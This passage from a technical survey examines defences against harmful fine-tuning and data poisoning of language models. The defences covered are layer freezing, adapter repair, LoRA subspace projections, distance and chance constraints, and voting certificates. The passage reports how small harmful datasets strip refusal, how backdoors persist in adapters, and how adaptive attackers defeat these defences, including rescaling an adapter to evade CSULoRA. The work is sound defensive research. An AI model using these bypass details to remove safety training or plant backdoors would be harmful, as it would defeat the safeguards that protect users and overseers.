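| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

The refusal rate fell sharply on all six models and never exceeded 4% in the study's runs with these boundaries. The attacker knew which layers were frozen but caused this drop with only ordinary training on the remaining layers.

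These runs used LoRA adapters, but SPPFT uses full fine-tuning with blocked gradients, so Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment that way. Refusal again ended at 0 to 1%. They also tested the bands that Li and colleagues had published for four models. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal was 0 to 1% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0 to 10% on Llama-2-7b-chat, 12 to 19% on gemma-2b-it and 1 to 5% on Phi-3-mini. They could not distinguish the published band from an equally wide band elsewhere on any of the four models. This shows that the original results on ordinary data don't carry over to harmful data, but it doesn't contradict those results.

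The attack also worked when only the first four layers were trainable. Refusal rates fell to between 0 and 32% on all six models, and Llama-Guard classified 50 to 95% of the answers as unsafe. Freezing any band of middle layers therefore still allows a successful attack if those first four layers remain trainable.

### Where the damage went

With the lower layers frozen, the attacked model is identical to the original up to the boundary, so patching those layers changes nothing and any recovery has to happen higher up. How much higher can't be deduced in advance. Lee and colleagues moved the boundary up through Llama in steps and measured the transition depth each time.

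| Llama layers frozen | Transition depth (three seeds) |
|---|---|
| none | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

Freezing the first six layers didn't change the depth of the transition, because the attack could still alter the same layers as before. Once the frozen region included layer 15, the transition moved to about ten layers above the region's upper boundary. The researchers tested one boundary on each of the other five models, and the transition moved to between two and nine layers above it.

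Patching in the opposite direction supports this. When Lee and colleagues inserted activations from the restricted Llama attack into the original model at layer 28, refusal dropped from at least 93% to zero. Activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left refusal at 78 to 85%. The late layers of the restricted model had acquired something that suppresses refusal.

### Where freezing helps

Freezing did protect refusal against smaller attacks. With five or ten harmful examples, Llama kept almost all of its refusal when its lower layers were frozen, but by 25 the protection had collapsed. The next table shows refusal rates, in percent, for the small attacks that worked when nothing was frozen.

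| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13 | 85–93 | 80–87 |

On Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the position of the frozen layers made a large difference. On Yi, freezing layers at the other end of the network worked almost as well, so the measured depth explains little of the protection there. OLMo-2-13B was left out because attacks with five or ten examples failed on it even without freezing.

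An operator is more likely to face a mostly good dataset, so Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples of which 5, 15 or 35% were harmful. At 5%, refusal stayed at 74 to 92% with the lower layers frozen, compared with 0 to 10% with nothing frozen and 2 to 6% in the matched control. The model still learned its task. Its loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, only slightly worse than with nothing frozen. At 15% harmful data, refusal fell to 8 to 14%, and at 35% it was at most 4%.

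Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data is a few percent harmful by accident, but not against anyone who chooses the fraction. Even the first half of that needs care. Five percent of 100 examples is five examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the percentage from that of the number. If the number is what counts, as it was for the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, a dataset of 10,000 examples with 5% harmful data would contain 500 harmful examples, far more than the freeze withstood. Nor is "ten examples" a certified radius, because all these attacks drew on a single harmful dataset. (Frozen layers can be part of a certified ensemble, but there the guarantee comes from counting votes.)

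The refusal rates also understate what freezing achieved in the larger attacks. Llama-Guard rated fewer answers unsafe for all six models when the lower layers were frozen, while the matched control showed almost none of this improvement. The share of answers that contained no recognised refusal but were rated safe by Llama-Guard rose from 7% to 30%, or 535 of 1,800. Only one of the 535 was gibberish, and two thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. For instance, when asked for a program that steals data from a company, the frozen Llama repeated the request and added that this "is highly illegal and unethical". Such an answer is no use to an attacker, but the same models still gave unsafe answers to 23–92% of the prompts.

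The two OLMo models resisted harmful fine-tuning much more when nearly all their layers were frozen. With only the last layer trainable, OLMo-2-7B still refused 66 to 73% of harmful prompts after training on 100 harmful examples, and OLMo-2-13B refused 90 to 96% and gave no unsafe answers. On the other four models, refusal fell to 13% or less with either one or two trainable layers. Qwen rarely refused but gave unsafe answers at most 3% of the time. An operator would still need to know how well a model can learn its intended task through a single layer, because the task results above come from the 18-layer freeze.

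### Repairing the model afterwards

The second half of the study is about repair. A defender who has both the original and the attacked weights can compute the difference for each matrix and break it into rank-one pieces, ordered by size (a singular value decomposition). After short attacks on the attention matrices of four models, removing the two largest pieces restored the refusal rate to 76–100%. Removing two random pieces never raised it above 26%.

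On Llama, ordinary changes in training weakened the repair. After short attention-only training, the repair restored 99% of the original refusal rate. That fell to 74% when the attack trained more kinds of weight matrix, and to 35% when it also ran for eight passes over the data instead of three. An adaptive attacker reduced it to zero. A detector meant to warn of failed repairs caught only 3 of 14.

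Lee and colleagues draw five checks from these failures:

- **Tell the attacker about the defence.** Both freezing and the two-piece repair ended at zero refusal under an attacker who knew about them.
- **Report a range.** A result at five harmful examples says little about a hundred.
- **Test harmless requests too.** One attempted repair brought refusal of harmful prompts to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
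- **Compare with a matched control.** Against the adaptive attacks, a projection in the style of Safe LoRA did no better than shrinking the update by the same amount.
- **Give the defender something to observe.** Otherwise the operator has no way of knowing when the defence has failed.

### Why finding a location is not enough

Patching and freezing test different models. Let a be the weights of the lower layers and b those of the upper layers. The original model is (a₀, b₀), and an unrestricted attack turns it into (a₁, b₁). Patching in the original activations at the boundary is equivalent to running (a₀, b₁), which refuses. Freezing keeps a₀ while the attack trains the upper layers, producing (a₀, b₂), which complies.

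There is no contradiction, because b₁ and b₂ come from different training runs. In the unrestricted attack, the lower layers changed too, so the upper layers did not have to override an intact refusal signal to lower the loss. With a₀ fixed, only changes in the upper layers can lower the loss. As Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama, the total update shrank to 0.55 times its size in the unrestricted attack, but the average update to each matrix that could still change grew to 1.57 times.

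The freeze protects refusal only if the model with frozen weights a₀ and trainable weights b refuses for every b that training on the attacker's data could reach. Patching tests only one b, taken from an attack that was run without the freeze.

Deleting weights to find the ones responsible for refusal has a similar limitation. Suppose a model refuses when a certain score is positive, and a small group of weights contributes +3 to it while all the others contribute nothing. Deleting the group brings the score to zero and stops the refusal, which correctly identifies where refusal comes from. But an attacker who cannot change the group can train the other weights to contribute −5. The score is then −2, and the model complies even though the group is unchanged.

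Different ways of locating refusal also give different results. Removing one direction from a model's activations nearly eliminates refusal, so Lee and colleagues looked for the last layer that writes to this direction. That layer was above the transition depth in two models and below it in two others. They cite a similar finding from work on editing facts in language models, where the layer that seems to store a fact is not the best one to edit.

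The transition depth also did not predict which models would keep refusing. It was about 53% of the way through the layers in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-13B, but when only the last layer was trainable, the refusal rate fell to 3% or less on Llama and stayed at 90% or more on OLMo.

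## Low-rank adapters and updates confined to a subspace

An operator who can't tell which layers to freeze can let every layer change but limit the form of the change. LoRA already does this by allowing each weight matrix only a low-rank update. Other methods confine the update to a subspace that seems safe, or keep the weights close to their starting values.

### Whether training fewer numbers helps

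A rank-8 adapter trains less than half a percent as many numbers as full fine-tuning, so one might expect poisoned data to have less effect on it. The neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing the start of training, makes this expectation more precise. For two examples x and x′, it measures how strongly a small gradient step on x′ changes the model's output on x. Take a single weight matrix W. Let h be the vector that enters it for x, and g the gradient of the model's output with respect to the vector that leaves it. The gradient with respect to W is ghᵀ, and the kernel is the inner product of two such gradients:

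K(x, x′) = (g · g′)(h · h′)

In LoRA, B starts at zero. The gradient with respect to A contains a factor of B, so at first only B moves, and its gradient is g(Ah)ᵀ. The kernel becomes

K_LoRA(x, x′) = (g · g′)(Ah · Ah′)

The adapter's output depends on each input only through the q numbers in Ah, where q is the rank, so the adapter can fit fewer independent patterns than full fine-tuning.

LoRA should resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning, because a backdoor is an extra rule on top of the task and an adapter has less room for extra rules. But an adapter also has less room to store wrong labels as isolated exceptions, so untargeted poisoning could distort the main task more.

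Suppose a backdoor trigger adds the same vector t to h on every input. LoRA can distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones unless At is zero, which practically never happens for a random A. If the entries of A are independent and Gaussian with variance 1/q, the squared length of At equals that of t on average, with a relative standard deviation of √(2/q), or 50% at rank 8. The trigger signal may therefore be somewhat weaker or stronger in the adapter than in full fine-tuning, but it doesn't disappear.

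Low rank has been a weak obstacle in experiments. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in adapters. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained on number sequences generated by a teacher model learned to answer in German when a prompt contained a certain name. It learned this with full fine-tuning and with adapters of every rank tested, from 1 to 64. In most of the full fine-tuning runs, the behaviour disappeared in later passes over the data, the opposite of what the kernel argument implies for backdoors. The optimiser mattered more than the rank, since adapters trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW never learned the behaviour.

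Unsafe training examples can also weaken a model's refusals when only low-rank adapters are trained. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on 19,000 ordinary examples mixed with 1,000 unsafe ones. The share of harmful prompts that the model answered without a recognised refusal phrase rose from 2.7% to 60.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 2.5% to 48.9% for Gemma-3-4B. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, models lost less refusal with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but the two methods used different learning rates.

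Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tried a much tighter restriction. They set the rank to 1, drew the vector a at random and froze it, and trained only the vector b, so that each update had the form

ΔW = baᵀ

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves 4,096 trainable numbers, or 0.02% of the total. Training on harmful examples restored harmful behaviour in every random trial. Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in parameter space, since a random search would almost never find one if they were rare.

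The form of a rank-one update may explain why it is enough to remove refusal. On an input h, the update changes the layer's output by b(a · h), so it shifts the output along the same direction b for every input, by an amount that depends on h. This would severely limit learning a complicated task, but removing refusal may require little more than such a shift, since deleting a single direction from a model's activations nearly eliminates refusal.

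### Backdoors that were there before

LoRA leaves the original weights in place, which can make a backdoor harder to remove if someone poisoned the base model during pretraining. Full fine-tuning on clean data may overwrite the backdoor, while an adapter has to counteract it. The certificates defined earlier don't protect against this poisoning, because they take the starting weights θ₀ as given and cover only changes to the fine-tuning data.

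Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, work out when an adapter succeeds. They consider a frozen linear classifier W₀ with an adapter ΔW, scaled by a factor s, and inputs of length 1. Suppose that on a triggered input the attacker's label leads the correct one by m, and that ΔW raises the correct label's relative score by u. The correct label then wins when

su > m, or s > m/u

To see what this ratio depends on, let σ₀ and σ_Δ be the most that W₀ and ΔW can stretch a vector. Up to a common constant, m equals ρ_bd σ₀, where ρ_bd is the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1. The adapter's help u is at least (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ, where ρ_cl measures how much the adapter supports the correct label on clean inputs and ρ_tr how much the trigger can disturb that support. So it is enough that

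s > ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ₀ / σ_Δ

provided that ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr. (The published proposition assumes only that the backdoor has at least strength ρ_bd. The conclusion needs an upper limit on its strength, so ρ_bd has to be the actual value.)

Luong and Chen found that σ_Δ was far smaller than σ₀ in every layer, so ordinary adapters rarely reach the threshold. They therefore blame the small size and poor alignment of the updates more than their low rank. Their remedy, RoRA, randomly drops some of the original weights during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalises overlap between the adapter and the main directions of the original weights. After training, it scales up each update until its largest singular value matches that of the original matrix.

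The test used text classifiers with a backdoor triggered by a rare token. The table gives the attack success rate in percent after fine-tuning on clean data. SST-2 and CR are sentiment datasets, and CoLA contains sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

| Model | Dataset | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 78 | 100 | 7 |
| BERT | CR | 43 | 93 | 3 |
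| BERT | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 14 | 100 | 6 |
| RoBERTa | CR | 46 | 100 | 7 |
| RoBERTa | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| LLaMA | SST-2 | 34 | 100 | 2 |
| LLaMA | CR | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| LLaMA | CoLA | 100 | 100 | 30 |

LoRA almost never removed the backdoor. Full fine-tuning failed completely in four of the nine cases, so an operator can't rely on it either. RoRA did worse when the trigger was a whole sentence. On CoLA, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa. Luong and Chen leave more recent adaptive attacks and very large models to future work.

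Unlike most defences against poisoned fine-tuning data, RoRA makes the update as strong as the original weights so that clean data can override an old backdoor. If the fine-tuning data also contain poison, the same rescaling amplifies the poison's effect on the adapter. An operator would have to decide whether to trust the base model or the new data more.

### A subspace built from trusted adapters

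If random subspaces contain harmful updates, perhaps a carefully chosen one does not. Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*, built one from 196 public LoRA adapters for flan-t5-large, a fairly small language model. The idea is that updates for legitimate tasks cluster in a small part of the space of possible updates, and that poisoned objectives need something outside it. The operator therefore trains only 128 coordinates z₁, …, z₁₂₈, and the update is

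ΔW = Δ₀ + z₁U₁ + … + z₁₂₈U₁₂₈

where the fixed matrices Δ₀ and U₁ to U₁₂₈ come from the pool of adapters. On clean classification data this matched ordinary LoRA. On tasks that the pool covered poorly, ordinary LoRA did better.

Polly first attacked the method with label inversion, in which the training data consistently teach the wrong label. Ordinary LoRA learned the inverted labels and answered only 3 to 26% of test examples correctly. The constrained model answered 62 to 96% correctly on tasks covered by the pool.

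The constrained model also could not fit corrupted data, and its training loss on such data was 120 times higher than on clean data. Polly suggests using this gap as a warning signal. This should work well when the whole dataset is corrupted, but a few bad examples among many good ones raise the average loss much less. If the gap holds for individual examples, a share f of corrupted data multiplies the average loss by 1 + 119f. The average loss would therefore be about 2.2 times its clean value with 1% corrupted data and 1.12 times with 0.1%, so the operator would have to check the losses of individual examples.

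The most informative test used an adaptive attacker, who optimised a backdoor within the subspace. On one task, where the backdoor's target behaviour resembled nothing in the pool, the attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 100% against ordinary LoRA. On another, where the target coincided with a common behaviour in the pool, it succeeded 85% of the time. The loss signal is unlikely to help in the second case, because such a high success rate means the model was able to fit the backdoor.

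Polly acknowledges that two tasks are too few to establish where the boundary lies. A backdoor that triggers an ordinary behaviour on the wrong input could be very damaging in practice, for example if a model approves a loan that should be refused or labels malware as safe.

Polly also states plainly that the method is "not a proof that no harmful behavior is expressible". The geometry shows why. For any two adapters Δ₁ and Δ₂ in the pool, the full span contains

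Δ₁ + t(Δ₂ − Δ₁)

for every number t, including −50 and 1,000. Such updates may behave like neither adapter. Trusting every adapter in the pool therefore doesn't amount to trusting every combination of them, and the defence also assumes that nobody has slipped a poisoned adapter into the pool.

### Projecting towards the aligned model

Safe LoRA, a method from 2024, takes its subspace from the alignment training itself. Many developers publish both a base model and an aligned version. For each matrix, the difference

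V = W_aligned − W_base

shows what alignment training changed, and Safe LoRA projects selected parts of a trained adapter onto the subspace that V defines. It removes the rest of the update in those parts, which may include things the model needed for its task.

CSULoRA, the method of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, softens this. A weight matrix has an input side and an output side, so they build one projector for each from the main directions of V. This splits the adapter's update into four blocks: one inside the subspace on both sides, two inside it on one side only, and one entirely outside. The first block stays as it is. Let E_b be the sum of the squared entries in one of the other blocks, E_in that of the first block, and E_all the total. Each of the other blocks shrinks by the factor

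1 / (1 + λ_b), where λ_b = E_b / (E_in + 0.05 E_all)

Suppose the first block has a sum of 1 and a single outside block has a sum of 9. Then λ_b is 9/1.5 = 6, and the outside block shrinks to a seventh of its size. A final step restores the adapter's original rank.

The researchers applied both corrections to the adapters trained on 5% unsafe data.

| Model | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | CSULoRA |
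|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful prompts answered (%) | 2.7 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, harmful prompts answered (%) | 2.5 | 48.9 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-following score | 73.6 | 83.0 | 80.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-following score | 76.5 | 84.4 | 85.1 | 85.8 |

Safe LoRA worked on one model and had no effect on the other. CSULoRA did very well on both, but the test used only one random seed and detected refusals by looking for set phrases. The comparison also lacks the control that Lee and colleagues recommend, an adapter simply shrunk by the same amount.

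Neither projection excludes harmful updates. For example, a subspace that contains V also contains −V, which turns the aligned matrix back into the base model's and so undoes the alignment training. An adapter of limited rank can hold only the largest pieces of −V, but CSULoRA's projectors keep those pieces. Only experiments can show whether poisoned data would ever steer training towards −V, and those done so far suggest that ordinary harmful examples don't do so by themselves.

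Someone who controls the adapter has an even easier way around CSULoRA. If an update lies wholly in one of the outside blocks, then λ_b = 1/0.05 = 20, and the correction divides the update by 21. This factor doesn't depend on the update's size, so an attacker can multiply the update by 21 beforehand, and the correction will return the update they intended. Someone who can only add examples to the data can't control the scale this directly. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call their method a practical correction and "not [...] a formal guarantee of safe behavior".

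The premise that safety has its own subspace is also in doubt. Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, examined five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They found that subspaces of the weights that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and that harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations. They conclude that defences based on subspaces face fundamental limits. If harmful and useful changes overlap, no projection can remove all of the harmful changes and keep all of the useful ones.

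Projection has also been popular for cleaning backdoored adapters from public collections. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, retrained adapters on five samples after defences had reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. After one pass over these samples, the success rate was back to 92 to 100% for standard projections. For a projection on both factors of the adapter, it was 49% after the first pass and 100% after the second. The retraining also started from a loss up to 5.7 times lower than when teaching the backdoor from scratch, so the projection had left most of the backdoor intact. With Fu and Gao's own method, the success rate stayed near zero after the first pass on models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

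If an operator fine-tunes in several rounds, a projection at the end of one round therefore offers little protection in the next. A constraint enforced throughout training doesn't have this weakness.

### Protecting what harmful prompts activate

GuardSpace, the null-space method of Zhang and colleagues, is such a constraint. It also initializes the adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts. Its guarantee covers only the stored activations, and the experiments measure how far the protection extends beyond them.

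Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics with a growing share of unsafe examples. The table shows the percentage of answers to unseen malicious prompts that a moderation classifier flagged as unsafe. The original model's percentage was 4.4%.

| Unsafe share of the data | LoRA | Safe LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 40.8 | 22.8 | 1.2 |
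| 10% | 56.0 | 36.0 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 34.0 | 33.2 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 40.8 | 2.4 |

The model still learned its task with GuardSpace, solving an average of 25.9% of the test problems over the five mixtures, against 24.5% with LoRA. On four newer models fine-tuned on data that was 10% unsafe, the unsafe share averaged 7.6% with GuardSpace and 53.5% with LoRA, compared with 6.7% before fine-tuning.

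Nearly all of the protection comes from the projector. At 10% contamination, the unsafe share was 52% without the projector, but only 5.2% when just the special starting point was replaced with LoRA's usual one. The share also depended on the number of stored prompts. It was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 3.6% and 5.2% with 220 or more, so a few hundred were enough for the protection to carry over to new prompts.

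GuardSpace is compatible with the finding by Lu and colleagues that harmful training succeeds in any random subspace, even though GuardSpace's projector leaves many directions free. Each of their random updates baᵀ affects an input activation h only through a · h, and a random a almost always overlaps somewhat with the activations of harmful prompts. GuardSpace replaces a with Pa, where P is the projector, so (Pa) · h is zero for every stored activation h and the update has no effect on it, whatever b is. The random-subspace attack shows that limiting the number of directions can't protect refusal, but it doesn't rule out protecting refusal by removing the particular directions that harmful prompts use.

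The projector did not fully preserve the model's behaviour on unseen harmful prompts, since the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning was often lower than in the original model. The change happened to be towards safety in these tests. The tested attack also mixed in harmful examples at fixed rates. An adaptive attacker would instead look for harmful requests whose activations lie far from the stored ones, perhaps in another language or a disguised format, and train on those.

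### Staying close to the original weights

A limit on the total distance between old and new weights is easy to enforce and applies to all prompts at once. Whether it protects refusal depends on how far the nearest harmful model is from the old weights.

Lu and colleagues tested this by training a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights within a small distance (the square root of the sum of squared weight changes) of their aligned values. At step 60, the weights had moved by 0.90 and a classifier rated 8% of the model's answers as harmful. At step 600, the distance was 0.88 and the classifier rated 73% as harmful. The weights had kept changing while staying about the same distance from their starting values. By comparison, ordinary training on harmless tasks moved the weights by more than 2.

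In this experiment, a harmful model was closer to the original than the models that ordinary training produces. To exclude it, the operator would have to set the radius below 0.88, which would limit all training to less than half its usual distance. A harmless task might still be learnable within that radius, since the harmful one was learned so close to the original. But other harmful models might be closer still. Guaranteeing that none are would require a bound like the one from the Lipschitz argument above, which allows almost no distance in deep networks.

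Limiting changes in the model's internal representations had the same result. Between steps 120 and 480, the average change stayed at about 35, but the harmful share rose from 12% to 59%. A small average change can still be concentrated in the parts of the representations that refusal depends on.

Defences that use a distance penalty also did badly under long training. Lisa, which pulls the weights back towards the aligned model, left an average harmful share of 52% on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 passes over data with 10% harmful examples, compared with 71% for undefended training. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 11% for the better of two versions of Lisa on Llama-2-7B-Chat, also with 10% unsafe data. The models and test conditions differ, so training length may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, a defence that looks adequate after a short run may fail in a longer one.

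Lu and colleagues instead propose penalizing changes to the model's last hidden state, the vector from which it computes next-token scores, on a few stored harmful prompts. With eight such prompts, the harmful share averaged 5.7% in the same test. They argue that fine-tuning can get around limits on internal parameters in many ways, but that a harmful answer has to pass through this final vector. That is true for each prompt separately, but the penalty covers only the stored prompts, and even on those it sets no hard limit on how much the vector can change.

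### A limit on how many refusals may weaken

Most penalties control only an average, which can hide a few serious failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) instead uses a chance constraint, which limits how many stored safe answers may become less likely.

The operator keeps n harmful or sensitive prompts with safe answers. Let δᵢ be the rise in the negative log-probability of the i-th safe answer since the start of fine-tuning. The constraint is

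(share of the n examples with δᵢ > τ) ≤ α

In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 0.05. A rise of 0.1 means the answer has lost about 9.5% of its probability, so at most one stored answer in twenty may lose more than that.

A share jumps as examples cross the threshold, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller:

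g(θ) = average of max(1 + β(δᵢ − τ), 0) − α

If g is at most zero, the original constraint holds. With their β of 10, the expression inside the average simplifies to max(10δᵢ, 0), so the condition becomes

average of max(δᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005

This is again an average, but improvements count as zero, so they cannot make up for losses. It also implies the original limit, because if more than 5% of the answers had δᵢ above 0.1, those alone would push the average above 0.005.

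Training starts with every δᵢ at zero, inside the permitted region. At each step, the method computes the ordinary fine-tuning direction −∇L and checks whether it would raise g too fast for the room that remains. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this:

d = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²)

Here κ sets how quickly the weights may approach the boundary. λ is usually zero far from the boundary, so training proceeds as normal. Near it, the correction cancels the part of the step that would cross the boundary.

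In continuous time and with exact gradients, the weights never leave the permitted region, whatever the fine-tuning data contain. The constraint therefore restricts the parameters in the same sense as the null-space condition, with an unlimited certified radius for the property it describes. In practice, the method takes finite steps and estimates g from small batches. Entesari and Fazlyab note that sampling noise can lead to violations, and they suggest a safety margin. An operator can also rule out violations without any theory by computing g on all stored examples after training and rejecting the model if g is above zero.

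The constraint may not hold for prompts outside the stored set. Training used the stored examples to choose the model, so the model may have preserved its answers to them and little else. For the same reason, Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. If the model had been chosen without looking at these examples, the inequality would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true share of violations is at most 1.7 percentage points above the share measured on 5,000 random examples, the number used in the experiments.

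A separate test set avoids this problem. Entesari and Fazlyab held out 700 harmful prompts, enough to bound the true rate of harmful answers at 4.6 percentage points above the measured rate. The bound holds for one trained model and for prompts from the same source as the test set. It isn't a certificate against poisoning, because a different poisoned dataset would produce a different model, and it doesn't cover prompts that an attacker picks for being unusual.

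Even on stored prompts, the constraint protects only the probability of one particular safe text. A refusal can be worded in so many ways that any specific fifty-word answer has a tiny probability. Keeping that probability nearly unchanged still allows, in principle, almost all of the remaining probability to move from other refusals to harmful answers. The probabilities of differently worded refusals probably rise and fall together, which is presumably why the method works.

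The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks, using 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They report that the method worked well and consistently outperformed seven other defences. An attack with 500 harmful examples is much larger than the ones that defeated frozen layers. The method requires a set of 5,000 safe examples and a second gradient computation at every step.

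## Splitting the data and voting: how an ensemble yields a certificate

Provable protection against poisoned data can also come from controlling which model sees which example. The operator splits the training set, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. Each poisoned example can then affect only one model's vote, so a few of them cannot overturn a large majority, however they were designed. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a certificate for image classifiers, and most later voting certificates refine it.

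### From examples to votes

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) has four steps:

1. Choose a number of shards S and a hash function h, which turns any example into a whole number.
2. Put each example t into the shard given by the remainder when h(t) is divided by S.
3. Train one model on each shard, with no access to the other shards.
4. For a new input, ask every model for a label and output the label with the most votes. If labels tie, output the one that comes first in a fixed order.

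The hash must depend only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. If the operator instead assigned examples to shards in rotation, inserting one example at the start would move every later example to a different shard and could change every model.

The proof compares D with any dataset D′ in ℬᵣ(D), which differs from D by at most r insertions and deletions. Each inserted or deleted example belongs to exactly one shard, so at least S − r shards are the same in D and D′. The models trained on those shards are also the same and cast the same votes. The remaining models, at most r, may vote for anything.

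Suppose the winning label has V votes and the runner-up has W. At worst, all r affected models switch from the winner to the runner-up. The winner then has V − r votes and the runner-up W + r, which leaves a lead of

V − W − 2r

The winner is therefore still ahead if its original lead was at least 2r + 1. A lead of exactly 2r ends in a tie, which the winner survives only if it comes first in the tie-breaking order.

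With 50 shards and a vote of 36 to 14, the lead is 22. Ten changes can at worst make the vote 26 to 24, so the prediction stands. An eleventh could tie it at 25 to 25, so the certified radius is 10, or 11 if the tie-breaking order favours the winner.

An attacker who knows the hash function can craft each poisoned image to land in a chosen shard. The proof already covers this because it assumes that every poisoned example lands in a different shard and changes that shard's vote. Actual attacks often achieve less. Ghitu and Wicker, who extended voting to text generation, poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, far more than an ensemble of 20 models could certify against. For one target, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time on a single model and 1.5% of the time on the ensemble.

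### Replacements and randomness

Replacing an example removes it from one shard and adds a new one, possibly to a different shard. This can change two votes, so a radius of 10 covers ten insertions but only five replacements. Changing only an image's label affects at most one vote, because the hash doesn't depend on the label and the image stays in its shard.

The proof also requires deterministic training, because otherwise an untouched shard could produce a different model on the next run. This is a real concern for language models, since results differed between seeds in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each shard before training and give each shard its own fixed random seed. The seeds differ between shards so that the models' errors are less alike.

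They also had to correct the training code they built on, which normalised images using statistics from the entire training set. With shared statistics, one inserted image would slightly alter the input to every model, and the proof would no longer hold. Anything else the operator computes from all the data, such as a tuned learning rate, would also invalidate the proof.

### How many shards the data can support

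The largest possible lead is S, from a unanimous vote, so the radius can never exceed S/2. More shards raise this limit but leave each model less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The median radius in the table is the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

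| Dataset | Shards | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

On MNIST, using more shards increased the radius and slightly lowered accuracy. On the other two datasets it reduced both, because weak models disagree, which shrinks the winning class's lead. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, the vote was wrong on more than half of the images even without an attack, so there is no median radius.

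The number of examples per shard does not explain the difference by itself. Both MNIST with 1,200 shards and CIFAR-10 with 1,000 leave each model about 50 images, but one task is much easier to learn from 50 images than the other. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore suggest estimating the largest useful number of shards by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples the task requires. (According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture, a similar ratio limits every defence.)

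These limits are restrictive for fine-tuning. One hundred harmful examples almost eliminated refusal in all six models that Lee and colleagues attacked. To certify an output against 100 inserted examples, an operator needs about 200 shards, even if the models trained on them all agree, and each shard must still contain enough data to teach the task.

Training time is less of an obstacle, since each example still goes to only one model. The main added computation comes from running S models on every input. Wang and Feizi reduced it by making each model narrower. A network's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, so they divided the width by √S. On 1.28 million reduced ImageNet photographs, training one full-size model took 5.3 hours on a single graphics card, while training 16 narrower ones took 2.9 hours in total. Classifying 50,000 images still took the 16 models 78 seconds,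 compared with 14 for the full-size model, because parts of the computation do not shrink with the square of the width. With 16 models, the certificate can also cover at most eight changes.

### Counting the damage more carefully

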